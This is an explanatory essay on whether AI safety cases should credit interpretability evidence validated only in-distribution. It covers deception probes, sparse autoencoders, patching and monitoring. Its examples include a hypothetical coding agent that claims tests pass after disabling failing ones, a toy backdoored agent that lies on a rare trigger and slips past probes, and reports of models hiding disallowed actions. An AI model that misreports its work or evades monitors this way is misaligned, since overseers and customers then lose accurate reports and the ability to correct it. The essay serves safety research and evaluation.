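# Should safety cases credit interpretability results that were validated only in-distribution?

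## Safety cases, interpretability evidence and what "validated in-distribution" means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft. Since about 2024, governments and AI developers have been interested in using them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and some developers already publish risk reports that serve part of the same purpose. Some of the evidence may come from interpretability, which covers methods that explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations instead of from its outputs alone. Researchers usually check an interpretability result on inputs similar to the ones they used to find it, and a result checked this way is validated in-distribution. A deployed model receives other inputs too, and its developer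 may continue to train it. Reviewers of the safety case therefore have to decide how much the result is worth outside the conditions in which it was tested.

### What a safety case contains

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain in 1965, when the nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after their own disasters. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to argue that the plant meets it. This approach is attractive for AI because detailed rules go out of date quickly in a fast-moving industry. But a review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted the danger that safety cases become mere paperwork, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them more on face validity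 than on conclusive evidence that they work.

Most later writers take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Def Stan 00-056, 2023). It describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which together must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Whoever signs a safety case therefore vouches for only one use in one setting. The standard also requires the contractor to supply diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument, and to do engineering work that could uncover counter-evidence. The ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), allows test results, analysis, history and expert judgement as evidence.

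*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the definition to AI and divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

- **Objectives** fix what "safe enough" means. In their illustration, a system poses unacceptable risk if its yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more.
- **Arguments** break an objective into smaller claims and explain why the evidence supports them.
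- **Evidence** covers test results, expert consultations, reports from red teams (people whose job is to break the safeguards) and the like.
- **Scope** sets out the conditions under which the argument holds: the version of the model, its safeguards, who has access and for how long, and which later changes call for a new safety case. Engineers of self-driving cars have a related notion, the operational design domain.

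The reader of a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the arguments have to overcome it.

Safety cases can use interpretability results as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists mechanistic evidence as one of seven families of evidence, alongside formal methods and field data. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that interpretability could detect misalignment, meaning unwanted goals or tendencies in a model, or help remove it. If it only detects misalignment, a red team or some other source has to support its accuracy. A safety case that uses an interpretability result therefore also needs to argue that the method behind it can be trusted.

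### Probes, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Many interpretability methods read the residual stream, a running sum that each layer adds to and passes to the next.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and returns a score for some property, such as deceptive intent. The simplest version, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned in training, and converts it into a value between 0 and 1. An engineer picks the threshold at which the probe raises an alarm. Training needs labelled examples, and deception is hard to label because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth,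 Spies and colleagues, 2026) narrows the target to "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Its training data uses cases where the transcript alone is enough to tell whether the assistant is being honest, as when a tool returns one result and the assistant reports another. The data set contains 163,016 such transcripts, half of them honest and half dishonest.

To validate a probe, researchers set aside some labelled examples before training and score the probe on them afterwards. They report the share of positive cases it catches and the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, or else the AUROC, which summarises performance over all thresholds and runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Both denied having the same hidden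 goal, but only one was lying. With thresholds fixed on in-distribution data, the most elaborate probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%. The team estimates that 0.74% of the labels in its training set are wrong. An error rate of that size hardly matters for a probe with a 10% false-alarm rate, but it matters a lot for one with a claimed rate of 1%, because even a perfect probe would seem to raise false alarms on lies mislabelled as honest.

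A probe finds only the property that somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders start from the other end and need no labels. They answer to a puzzle about neurons, many of which respond to unrelated things (cats and cars, say). According to the superposition hypothesis, which Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, set out at length, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept an overlapping combination of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap by rewriting the activations as a sum:

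activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f is a strength, zero or positive. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total of the strengths, so nearly all of them are zero on any one token. A direction and its strength together form a feature, which researchers name after the text on which it is most active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

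Templeton and colleagues tested their features for specificity and influence. To test specificity, they had a second model rate from 0 to 3 how well a piece of text matched the feature's supposed meaning, using roughly 1,000 activations per feature from the autoencoder's training data. To test influence, they set a feature to an artificial strength and observed the output. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its natural maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They had more difficulty testing whether a feature becomes active *whenever* its concept is present. A safety monitor depends on that property, because a "deception" feature could fire only on deception and still miss most instances of it.

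A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out one behaviour. In a much-studied example, one component finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and another copies the token that came after it. The main evidence for circuits comes from interventions, above all activation patching. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces this method to four ingredients: a clean input, a corrupted input, a place inside the model and a number that measures the behaviour. For example, the clean input might be "The capital of France is", the corrupted input "The capital of Italy is", and the number how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". If the preference is +4 on the clean input and −4 on the corrupted one, the two runs differ by 8 points. The researcher then runs the corrupted input again, copies in the clean run's activations at one place, and gets +2.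 The patch has recovered 6 of the 8 points, a score of 0.75, so that place carries much of what the model uses to tell the two countries apart.

In ablation, the reverse test, the researcher deletes a component, or replaces its output with something uninformative, and checks whether the behaviour disappears. The textbook counts evidence for a circuit as strong only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Even a successful patch, it says, shows only that a state matters for the behaviour "on the tested distribution".

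### A coding agent and its deception probe

Suppose a company wants to sell a coding agent, a language model that reads a customer's code, edits files, runs the tests and reports back. The company worries that the agent may misreport its work, such as by saying that all tests pass after switching off the ones that failed. It trains a probe on the model's activations to score each report, and a human reviews every report the probe flags. The company validates the probe on 2,000 labelled reports that it set aside, half of them deceptive. The probe flags 950 of the 1,000 deceptive reports and 10 of the 1,000 honest ones. The safety case therefore reports that the probe catches 95% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate on held-out data.

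The company and its figures are hypothetical, but the figures are similar to those Hollinsworth and colleagues measured. The result is solid for the setting in which it was tested. With samples of this size, the 95% confidence intervals are about 93.5% to 96.3% for the catch rate and about 0.5% to 1.8% for the false-alarm rate. These intervals account only for sampling variation within one pool of reports, using one probe on one model.

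### How a result leaves its validation distribution

The validation distribution consists of the kinds of input on which a result was checked and their relative frequencies. A change in the frequencies alone can change a probe's catch rate. Suppose 800 of the company's deceptive reports concerned test results, and the probe caught 98% of these. The other 200 concerned commands the agent had run, and the probe caught 83% of those. Overall, it caught 950 of 1,000, or 95%. If customers encounter the two kinds in the opposite proportion, the catch rate falls to 86%, even though the company tested both kinds.

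More often, the inputs in deployment differ from those used in validation. People who build deception data sets have to manufacture most of the deception, because models seldom lie unprompted, and manufactured lies have recognizable features. In the data set of Hollinsworth and colleagues, 76% of the transcripts come from existing data sets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?". Only 5.5% contain any reasoning by the model, and for almost every model they probed, other models had written all of the text. The team calls the data "largely artificial" and therefore tests its probes separately on long agent transcripts. The hypothetical company has the same problem, because its customers will have programming languages and incentives to cut corners that are missing from the 2,000 reports.

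A probe's weights are fitted to one set of activations, and further training changes those activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. This result does not generalise simply. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes from four base models transferred unchanged to two successors of each. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), however, assumes that probes need retraining after a model upgrade and looks for ways to transfer them without new labels.

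Moving from a model organism to a production model is also a change of this sort. Researchers can score a detector on a model organism because they put the flaw there themselves. They can't compute the same score on a production model, because they don't know whether it has a flaw or what form the flaw would take.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires the contractor to review and update the safety case so that it remains valid, and ASEMS requires a contractor who wants to reuse old data to show that they apply to the updated system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety-case work on AI alignment for seldom treating the case as a tool for a system's whole life. Even a carefully scoped case may miss changes that undermine interpretability evidence. The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues allows a margin for capability gains after release and requires a new case once the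 system has used it up. But the margin doesn't limit how far the activations may drift, so a probe could fail while the system is still well within it. Keeping a safety case valid is even harder for companies that build on someone else's model because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier may update the model without notice.

Patching, ablation and steering all change a model's internal activations as it runs, and the resulting state may be one that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens with a simple geometric example. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the disc's right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at its top edge gives a new state about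 1.41r from the centre, well outside the disc, even though both original states were natural. The paper also measures such departures in three widely used methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstruction.

Whether a departure from the model's normal activations does harm depends on the claim being tested. A change in directions that don't affect later layers leaves the overall computation the same. Grant and colleagues worry more about a change that activates a pathway that is dormant in normal use. The model may then produce the output the researcher predicted through that pathway, so the experiment seems to confirm a circuit that is not the real one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues showed patching could succeed through a dormant parallel pathway, and that Wu and colleagues then questioned how common the effect was. The paper also lists remedies,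 such as causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones resampled from other inputs so that the test stays closer to normal operation.

This kind of shift is unusual because the validation itself departs from normal use. A researcher can choose entirely ordinary prompts and still test the model in states it never enters by itself. The company's held-out test avoids this problem because a probe only reads the model's activations. The problem would appear if the company tried to strengthen its case by pushing the activations along the probe's direction and showing that the agent became more candid.

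### Which sentence does the number support?

Templeton and colleagues describe a hope that interpretability could act as a "test set for safety", which would reveal whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in use. For that, they say, one has to know that the analysis holds off-distribution. The coding agent makes the difficulty concrete. Its safety case could contain any of these sentences, with the 95% figure cited after each:

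- On reports drawn in the same way as the test set, from the tested version of the model, the probe flags about 95% of the deceptive ones.
- The probe will flag about 95% of the deceptive reports that the agent writes for customers.
- The probe will go on doing so after the next round of training.
- The agent seldom deceives its customers.
- The risk of serious harm from deception by the agent is below the limit in the objectives.

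The held-out test supports the claim about reports drawn in the same way, subject to sampling error and wrong labels. Every other claim needs a premise that the test did not examine. Applying the result to customers' work requires that the work resemble the test set closely enough, and applying it after the next round of training requires that the relevant activations stay roughly where they were. To conclude that an agent is honest because the probe flags nothing, one has to assume that the kinds of lies the probe misses are rare. To conclude that the risk is low, one also has to know how much harm a missed lie can do.

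For Lee and colleagues, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that leads from those facts to a claim. A reviewer can accept the 95% as a fact about 1,000 reports and still question the rule. Credit is the amount by which a piece of evidence may lower the risk estimated in a safety case. The open questions are how much credit a reviewer should give the 95% for each sentence after the one about the test set, and what further evidence the reviewer would need before giving more.

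## The case for crediting a known mechanism beyond the tested inputs

The most generous answer to these questions relies on the difference between sampling a model's outputs and explaining them. A behavioural test only samples outputs, so any conclusion a reviewer draws about other inputs is extrapolation. An account of the mechanism explains why the model produces an output, so a reviewer can infer the output on any untested input where the same mechanism operates. Similarly, an engineer who knows how a bridge carries its load doesn't need to drive every possible lorry across it. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes this as the purpose of the field, since anyone who has a model's "circuit diagram" can predict how the model will act in novel situations.

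The argument is stronger when the concern is deception, because the outputs themselves are in doubt. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares looking for deceit in a model's external behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable. An honest model and a model that behaves well only when it expects a test could give identical answers throughout testing, in which case any difference between them during that time would be internal.

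### A network that adds on a circle

The best example of a mechanism that covers untested inputs comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (transformers are the design behind language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training question right while still doing badly on the others. Its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

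The finished network adds by rotation:

1. It turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It does this for five values of *k*, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* with the school identity cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and its partner for the sine. The result is the angle for *a* + *b*.
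3. For every candidate answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) and adds up the results for the five frequencies. The candidate with the highest total wins.

The last step shows why the explanation holds for every input. A cosine equals 1 only at a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, meaning *c* is correct. If the five waves count equally, the right answer always scores 5, and a wrong answer's score depends only on how far off it is, whatever *a* and *b* are. One can therefore check 112 distances instead of comparing each of 12,769 right answers with 112 wrong ones, which would take about 1.4 million comparisons. The highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16 and scores about 2.6. With a single frequency, the margin would be tiny, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998 and the right answer would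 score 1.

Nanda and colleagues have good evidence that the network works this way. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's raw scores. Deleting the five frequencies reduces its accuracy to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improves it. The training history matters more for the question of credit. Midway through training, the network already scored 100% on its training questions, as the finished network does, so no test on those questions could have distinguished the two. Measures based on the five frequencies could distinguish them, and these improved steadily before accuracy on the other questions jumped. The team devised the measures after analyzing the finished network, so they did not predict the jump in advance. Even so, the measures show that two mechanisms can look the same on familiar inputs but differ on others, and that the difference can be detected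 inside the network.

A language model differs from the addition task in ways that may limit how much of this carries over. In the addition task, researchers can list every input, and a formula gives the right answer to each. The explanation left 5% of the variance unexplained. An exceptionless guarantee would have to bound that remainder, as compact proofs attempt to do, but here it did no harm because the team could run every question. Testing could therefore cover all the inputs that the explanation covered. A language model has more possible prompts than anyone could run, nobody has a formula for "honest", and the same weights are used for thousands of tasks at once.

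The addition network also had the advantage that its mathematics was already in the textbooks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how much an interpretation can depend on knowing the right mathematics. It found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime, like the addition network, use only a few frequencies when analysed in suitable coordinates. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents, and those exponents are the suitable coordinates. In the coordinates researchers had used before, the networks had seemed to use nearly all frequencies together, which the researchers took as a sign of a messier algorithm. Nobody knows which coordinates would make a language model's plans look equally simple.

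An explanation may also apply to only one network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same addition task. Nanda and colleagues found broadly consistent results across several depths and primes, so not every change matters. But a developer who retrains a model can't assume that the old explanation still applies.

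### Olah's claim that no such mechanism exists

Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and has led much of this research, wants to reach the kind of conclusion about language models that the addition network allows. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he says that safety calls for claims like "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers the worst case, including inputs outside the distribution, whereas machine learning normally deals with averages over a distribution. He suggests that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, such as when an agent works out the right date but reports another, rather than simply misremembering it. Olah admits that nobody has a clear way to capture this distinction.

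He would support such a claim by listing the model's features, since nobody can list all its inputs. A complete set of features, he suggests, would let researchers cover all of the model's behaviour "in some sense". The argument would be that everything the model does, it does with these features and the connections between them, and that researchers have examined them all and found none that work together to deceive on purpose. It would follow that no prompt can set off deliberate deception. If the premises held, the conclusion would cover even prompts that nobody has written, and the argument would not depend on the validation distribution.

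It is difficult to list all of a model's features, and a feature's absence from an incomplete list proves little. Current lists are very incomplete: Amodei guesses that even a small model may have a billion features or more, far beyond the dictionaries built for Claude 3 Sonnet. Even a complete list would not be enough. A model that can follow the plot of *Othello* has to represent deceit, so researchers will find features for deceit in any capable model. They would have to rule out that the model uses some combination of those features to mislead the person it is talking to, and there are vastly more combinations than features. Olah himself calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and he hopes that features fall into families regular enough to study together.

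Olah is also strict about evidence. A network that recognises dogs has, in the layer just before its dog-head detector, separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that layer will seem to find a dog detector that the network has not yet built, because the parts together predict the dog so well. Olah therefore prefers to work upwards from small circuits, where claims about behaviour can be checked by mathematical reasoning. The case for generous credit thus applies only to mechanisms, and the coding company's 95% probe doesn't qualify merely because it reads activations.

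### Amodei's brain scan

Amodei asks for less than Olah. He wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Such a check-up could be useful even if it missed some problems. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet strongly that it would become a reliable diagnostic even for very advanced models within five to ten years. His most direct evidence was an exercise in which a red team planted a flaw in a model and several blue teams looked for it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but the blue teams knew the model had a flaw.

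Amodei gives such a scan weight because it is independent of training. Training may reward a model for seeming aligned, so independent evidence is worth more than evidence used in training. Like Templeton and colleagues, he compares interpretability to a test set. He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on interpretability outputs. They should also avoid consulting the scan too often while adjusting one training run, since each consultation leaks a little information about the test into training. A reviewer who credits a clean scan for its independence would therefore want to know how many earlier scans found problems, and what the developer changed after each.

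### Grosse's sketch of a safety case

Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to turn these hopes into an argument that a reviewer could assess. His *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) concerns AI Safety Level 4, Anthropic's tier for models that could contribute to catastrophe through misuse or by acting autonomously. One sketch relies on interpretability and is meant to support the claim that a model which may well be capable of sabotage is not attempting it.

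The developer uses dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, to find "features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and then monitors them during internal and external deployment. If they activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. Two further kinds of evidence support the monitor. In steering experiments, researchers turn a feature up and check that the model behaves as the feature's label implies. In red-blue games, one team builds model organisms with hidden bad intentions and another team tries to expose them.

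The sketch improves on a one-off inspection because monitoring continues during deployment. The developer keeps checking the inputs that matter and has committed in advance to act on the findings. But if the monitor flags nothing, the model may have no harmful plans, or the monitor may fail to detect them. Treating the absence of flags as evidence of safety assumes that the dictionary contains the right features, that their labels still fit in situations unlike those used for labelling, and that a model can't carry out a harmful plan without activating those features. The red-blue games test these assumptions on flaws that people planted, so relying on their results also assumes that a flaw that arose by itself in training would look the same inside the model.

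*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how the developer would find such features. By design, they rarely activate in ordinary use, because otherwise the roll-back rule would retire every model at once. Yet automatic labelling needs examples of a feature activating, and an autoencoder cannot learn a direction that never appears in its training data. Somebody must therefore first produce inputs on which the model forms a harmful intent, so the scheme is again only as good as the range of inputs people thought to try. This is the most damaging objection to the sketch, because it brings back the problem that knowledge of the mechanism was supposed to remove.

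The forum post *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* quotes Grosse conceding that none of the three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage. Anthropic's first real attempt at a safety case was also less tidy than the sketches. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the six months of work behind the company's pilot sabotage report on its model Claude Opus 4, which traced nine representative pathways to catastrophe over 60 pages. Separate arguments from capability, alignment and control proved inadequate for present models. If that experience is typical, real safety cases will use interpretability alongside other evidence and will seldom rely on it to support the whole claim.

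### Detecting misalignment and removing it

Grosse's sketch uses interpretability to detect misalignment, one of the two roles that AISI gives it. Detection doesn't change the model, and finding nothing is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have found misalignment if it were there. AISI therefore wants any red team that vouches for the detector to be capable and well motivated. In the other role, interpretability helps to remove the misalignment. The safety claim is then about the altered model, so measurements on the original can't show whether it is true.

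Removing lies also requires a better understanding of the mechanism than detecting them does. Suppose the coding agent's lies leave a harmless trace in its activations, and the probe has learned to detect that trace. The probe may work well as long as the trace accompanies the lies. If the company trains the trace away, the agent will keep lying and the probe will no longer detect it. Only someone who knows what produces the lies can remove them, and that person can also best predict what will happen on new inputs.

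### Which experiments support which claims

The careful version of the case comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They accept that knowledge of a mechanism can carry over to new inputs, and they ask what a researcher has to do to earn it. Their framework is the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

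| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go along with refusal? | One can read refusal off this layer | Whether this layer produces refusal |
| Does changing the activations change refusal? | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
| On one prompt that got past the safeguards, what change would have led to refusal? | This change would have done so on that run | Whether it would on other prompts, unless one has a model of what causes what |

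Even a successful intervention, the best evidence that most circuit research offers, supports a claim only under the tested conditions. Patching can show that a set of components is enough to shift the behaviour even when another pathway would have worked just as well. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supports. They sorted the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which may be just professional habit, so the count reflects the field's language more than its findings.

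Joshi and colleagues argue that extending a result to new inputs requires evidence against rival explanations. These are explanations that fit the tests equally well but make different predictions on other inputs. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't tell them apart, however often it is repeated, but a magnet will. Similarly, if every cheerful text in a data set is about holidays, no method can separate cheerfulness from holidays, and adding more texts of the same kind won't help. Someone has to vary one without the other. Given enough such variation, some methods have been proven to recover the underlying concepts, except for their order and scale.

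Suppose nearly all the deceptive reports in the coding company's data concern failed tests, and nearly all the honest ones concern tests that passed. The probe may then have learned to recognise failure rather than deception, and it would score just as well on the held-out reports. The company can distinguish these explanations by testing the probe on honest reports of failures and deceptive reports about work that went well. If the probe classifies those correctly, the company has a reason to expect it to work on customers' reports with a different mix of failures and successes, but no evidence about differences it did not test, such as a new programming language.

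Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is not ready for use on large models. They describe counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain, and they say it is an open research question whether formal criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will affect.

### If nobody can understand the whole model

Many researchers doubt that anyone will understand a frontier model well enough for Olah's argument. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He was replying to Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, who is far more hopeful. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread its main evidence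 for superposition. For example, he says the well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape that they share. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Chris Potts of Stanford called this little more than a hunch. Even if it is right, researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the neurons can do in combination.

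The large research teams have meanwhile changed priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, first author on the modular addition paper, dismisses the pursuit of near-complete understanding as basically useless. In the study he was describing, the method that had worked was subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from those on another.

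Anthropic's team, long the home of the full programme, followed in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus on decomposing models completely but now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey argues that other problems have become urgent, though he doesn't call full decomposition impossible. He says that models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that they increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less.

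A defender of generous credit can use this to answer the objection. Developers can learn why a model did a particular thing without understanding the whole model, and a cause found in one incident may well operate in others. Internal evidence also becomes more valuable as the alternatives get worse, though needing a method is no evidence that it works. But without the complete list of parts, a developer can't tell a reviewer that no mechanism for deliberate deception exists, only that its tools have found the causes of certain incidents and would probably detect them again. Joshi and colleagues would also challenge the pragmatists. Success on a practical task supports a conclusion about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the task and fail in those situations, and somebody still has to design a test that does so.

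## The case for refusing credit beyond the tested inputs

A reviewer who refuses credit gives the coding company's 95% figure no weight beyond the test reports it describes. Interpretability is meant to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers in testing. The reviewer argues that it can't do this reliably while every check, internal or external, uses the same range of inputs.

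### Two agents that pass the same checks

Imagine a toy version of the coding agent. It receives a number *s*, which is 1 if the customer's tests failed and 0 if they passed. It also receives twenty numbers, *t*₁ to *t*₂₀, each 1 or 0, that describe the job: whether the code handles payments, whether it is written in Java, and so on. The agent outputs 1 to report a failure and 0 to report success. Compare two such agents:

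- Agent A outputs *s*, so it always tells the truth.
- Agent B computes *h* = max(0, *t*₁ + … + *t*₂₀ − 19) and outputs *s* × (1 − *h*).

The twenty numbers add up to 20 only if all of them are 1. In that case *h* is 1, and B reports success whatever happened. Otherwise *h* is 0, and B behaves exactly like A.

If each feature is present in half of all jobs, independently of the others, the trigger occurs on average once in 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) jobs. A validation set of 2,000 jobs will miss it 99.8% of the time. When it does, A and B give identical outputs and have identical activations, except for B's *h*, which is always 0. A probe's weight on *h* can then take any value without changing the scores, and an autoencoder can't learn a direction for *h* because it never varies. Patching *h* from one run into another replaces a zero with a zero, and deleting it has no effect. A circuit analysis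 would therefore indicate that *h* plays no part in the behaviour, which is correct for those 2,000 jobs.

Over ten million jobs, B would meet its trigger about ten times. The trigger could also be much more common in use than in testing. If customers' jobs all had the twenty features and test jobs lacked them, B would lie about every failure.

A defender of interpretability can answer that *h* is visible in B's weights, and that a researcher could set *h* to 1 and see the report change. This is a good answer, and it explains why the addition network deserved credit, since Nanda and colleagues had a formula that covered every input. But in a language model, many components may be inactive on any particular test set, and nobody can tell from the weights what each would do. Setting one to an artificial value also raises the problem Grant and colleagues described, that the model may never enter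 that state by itself. B does enter it, but the researcher can't know that without finding the trigger. The example therefore counts against evidence gathered on the validation inputs, which is most of the evidence interpretability now offers, though it wouldn't count against a full understanding of the weights.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Agents A and B are contrived, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for a similar ambiguity in networks trained in the ordinary way. They examined whether interpretability's own tests pick out a single explanation of what a network does. One of their networks computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

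Researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly on the validation data. They found an average of 536 ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or 45,543 in all. They also searched the network for two candidate algorithms and found both, in 159 different placements. Every placement got a perfect score on a demanding form of patching, which checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

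A network can compute XOR by at least two methods. One is "at least one input is 1, but not both". The other is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same answer for all four pairs of inputs, so no test of the outputs can tell them apart. But if further training destroyed whatever detects "both", a network using the first method would start to output 1 when both inputs are 1, while a network using the second has no such detector. A developer who had settled on the wrong method would therefore mispredict the effect of the update, even though their explanation had matched every test result.

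When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts probably overstate the trouble for a safety case. The same algorithm in different neurons is counted as two conflicting explanations. That difference matters for where to attach a monitor, but much less for whether a model lies. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns far more than four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to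 vanish at scale should show why.

The paper also discusses a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, even if it isn't the only one. In the XOR network, all the explanations predict the right answer for every pair of inputs, so the ambiguity does no harm. For a language model, though, someone has to check the predictions, and the check covers only the inputs they used. The pragmatic reply therefore justifies relying on a non-unique explanation only within the tested range.

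### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many small regions without correcting for chance hits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI, in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other causal methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If a method produces an explanation whether or not there is a mechanism to explain, its output alone is poor evidence of a mechanism.

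The paper proposes a statistical check. Run the same method on *N* randomised copies of the network and count how many, *m*, score at least as well as the real one. Then

p = (1 + *m*) / (*N* + 1)

is a p-value for the hypothesis that the finding needs no learned computation. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. When the paper applied this check to probes that sort film reviews into positive and negative, every layer of the language model BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, and no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For the locations of places on a map, the final layers of another model clearly beat their randomised versions, so the check doesn't condemn everything.

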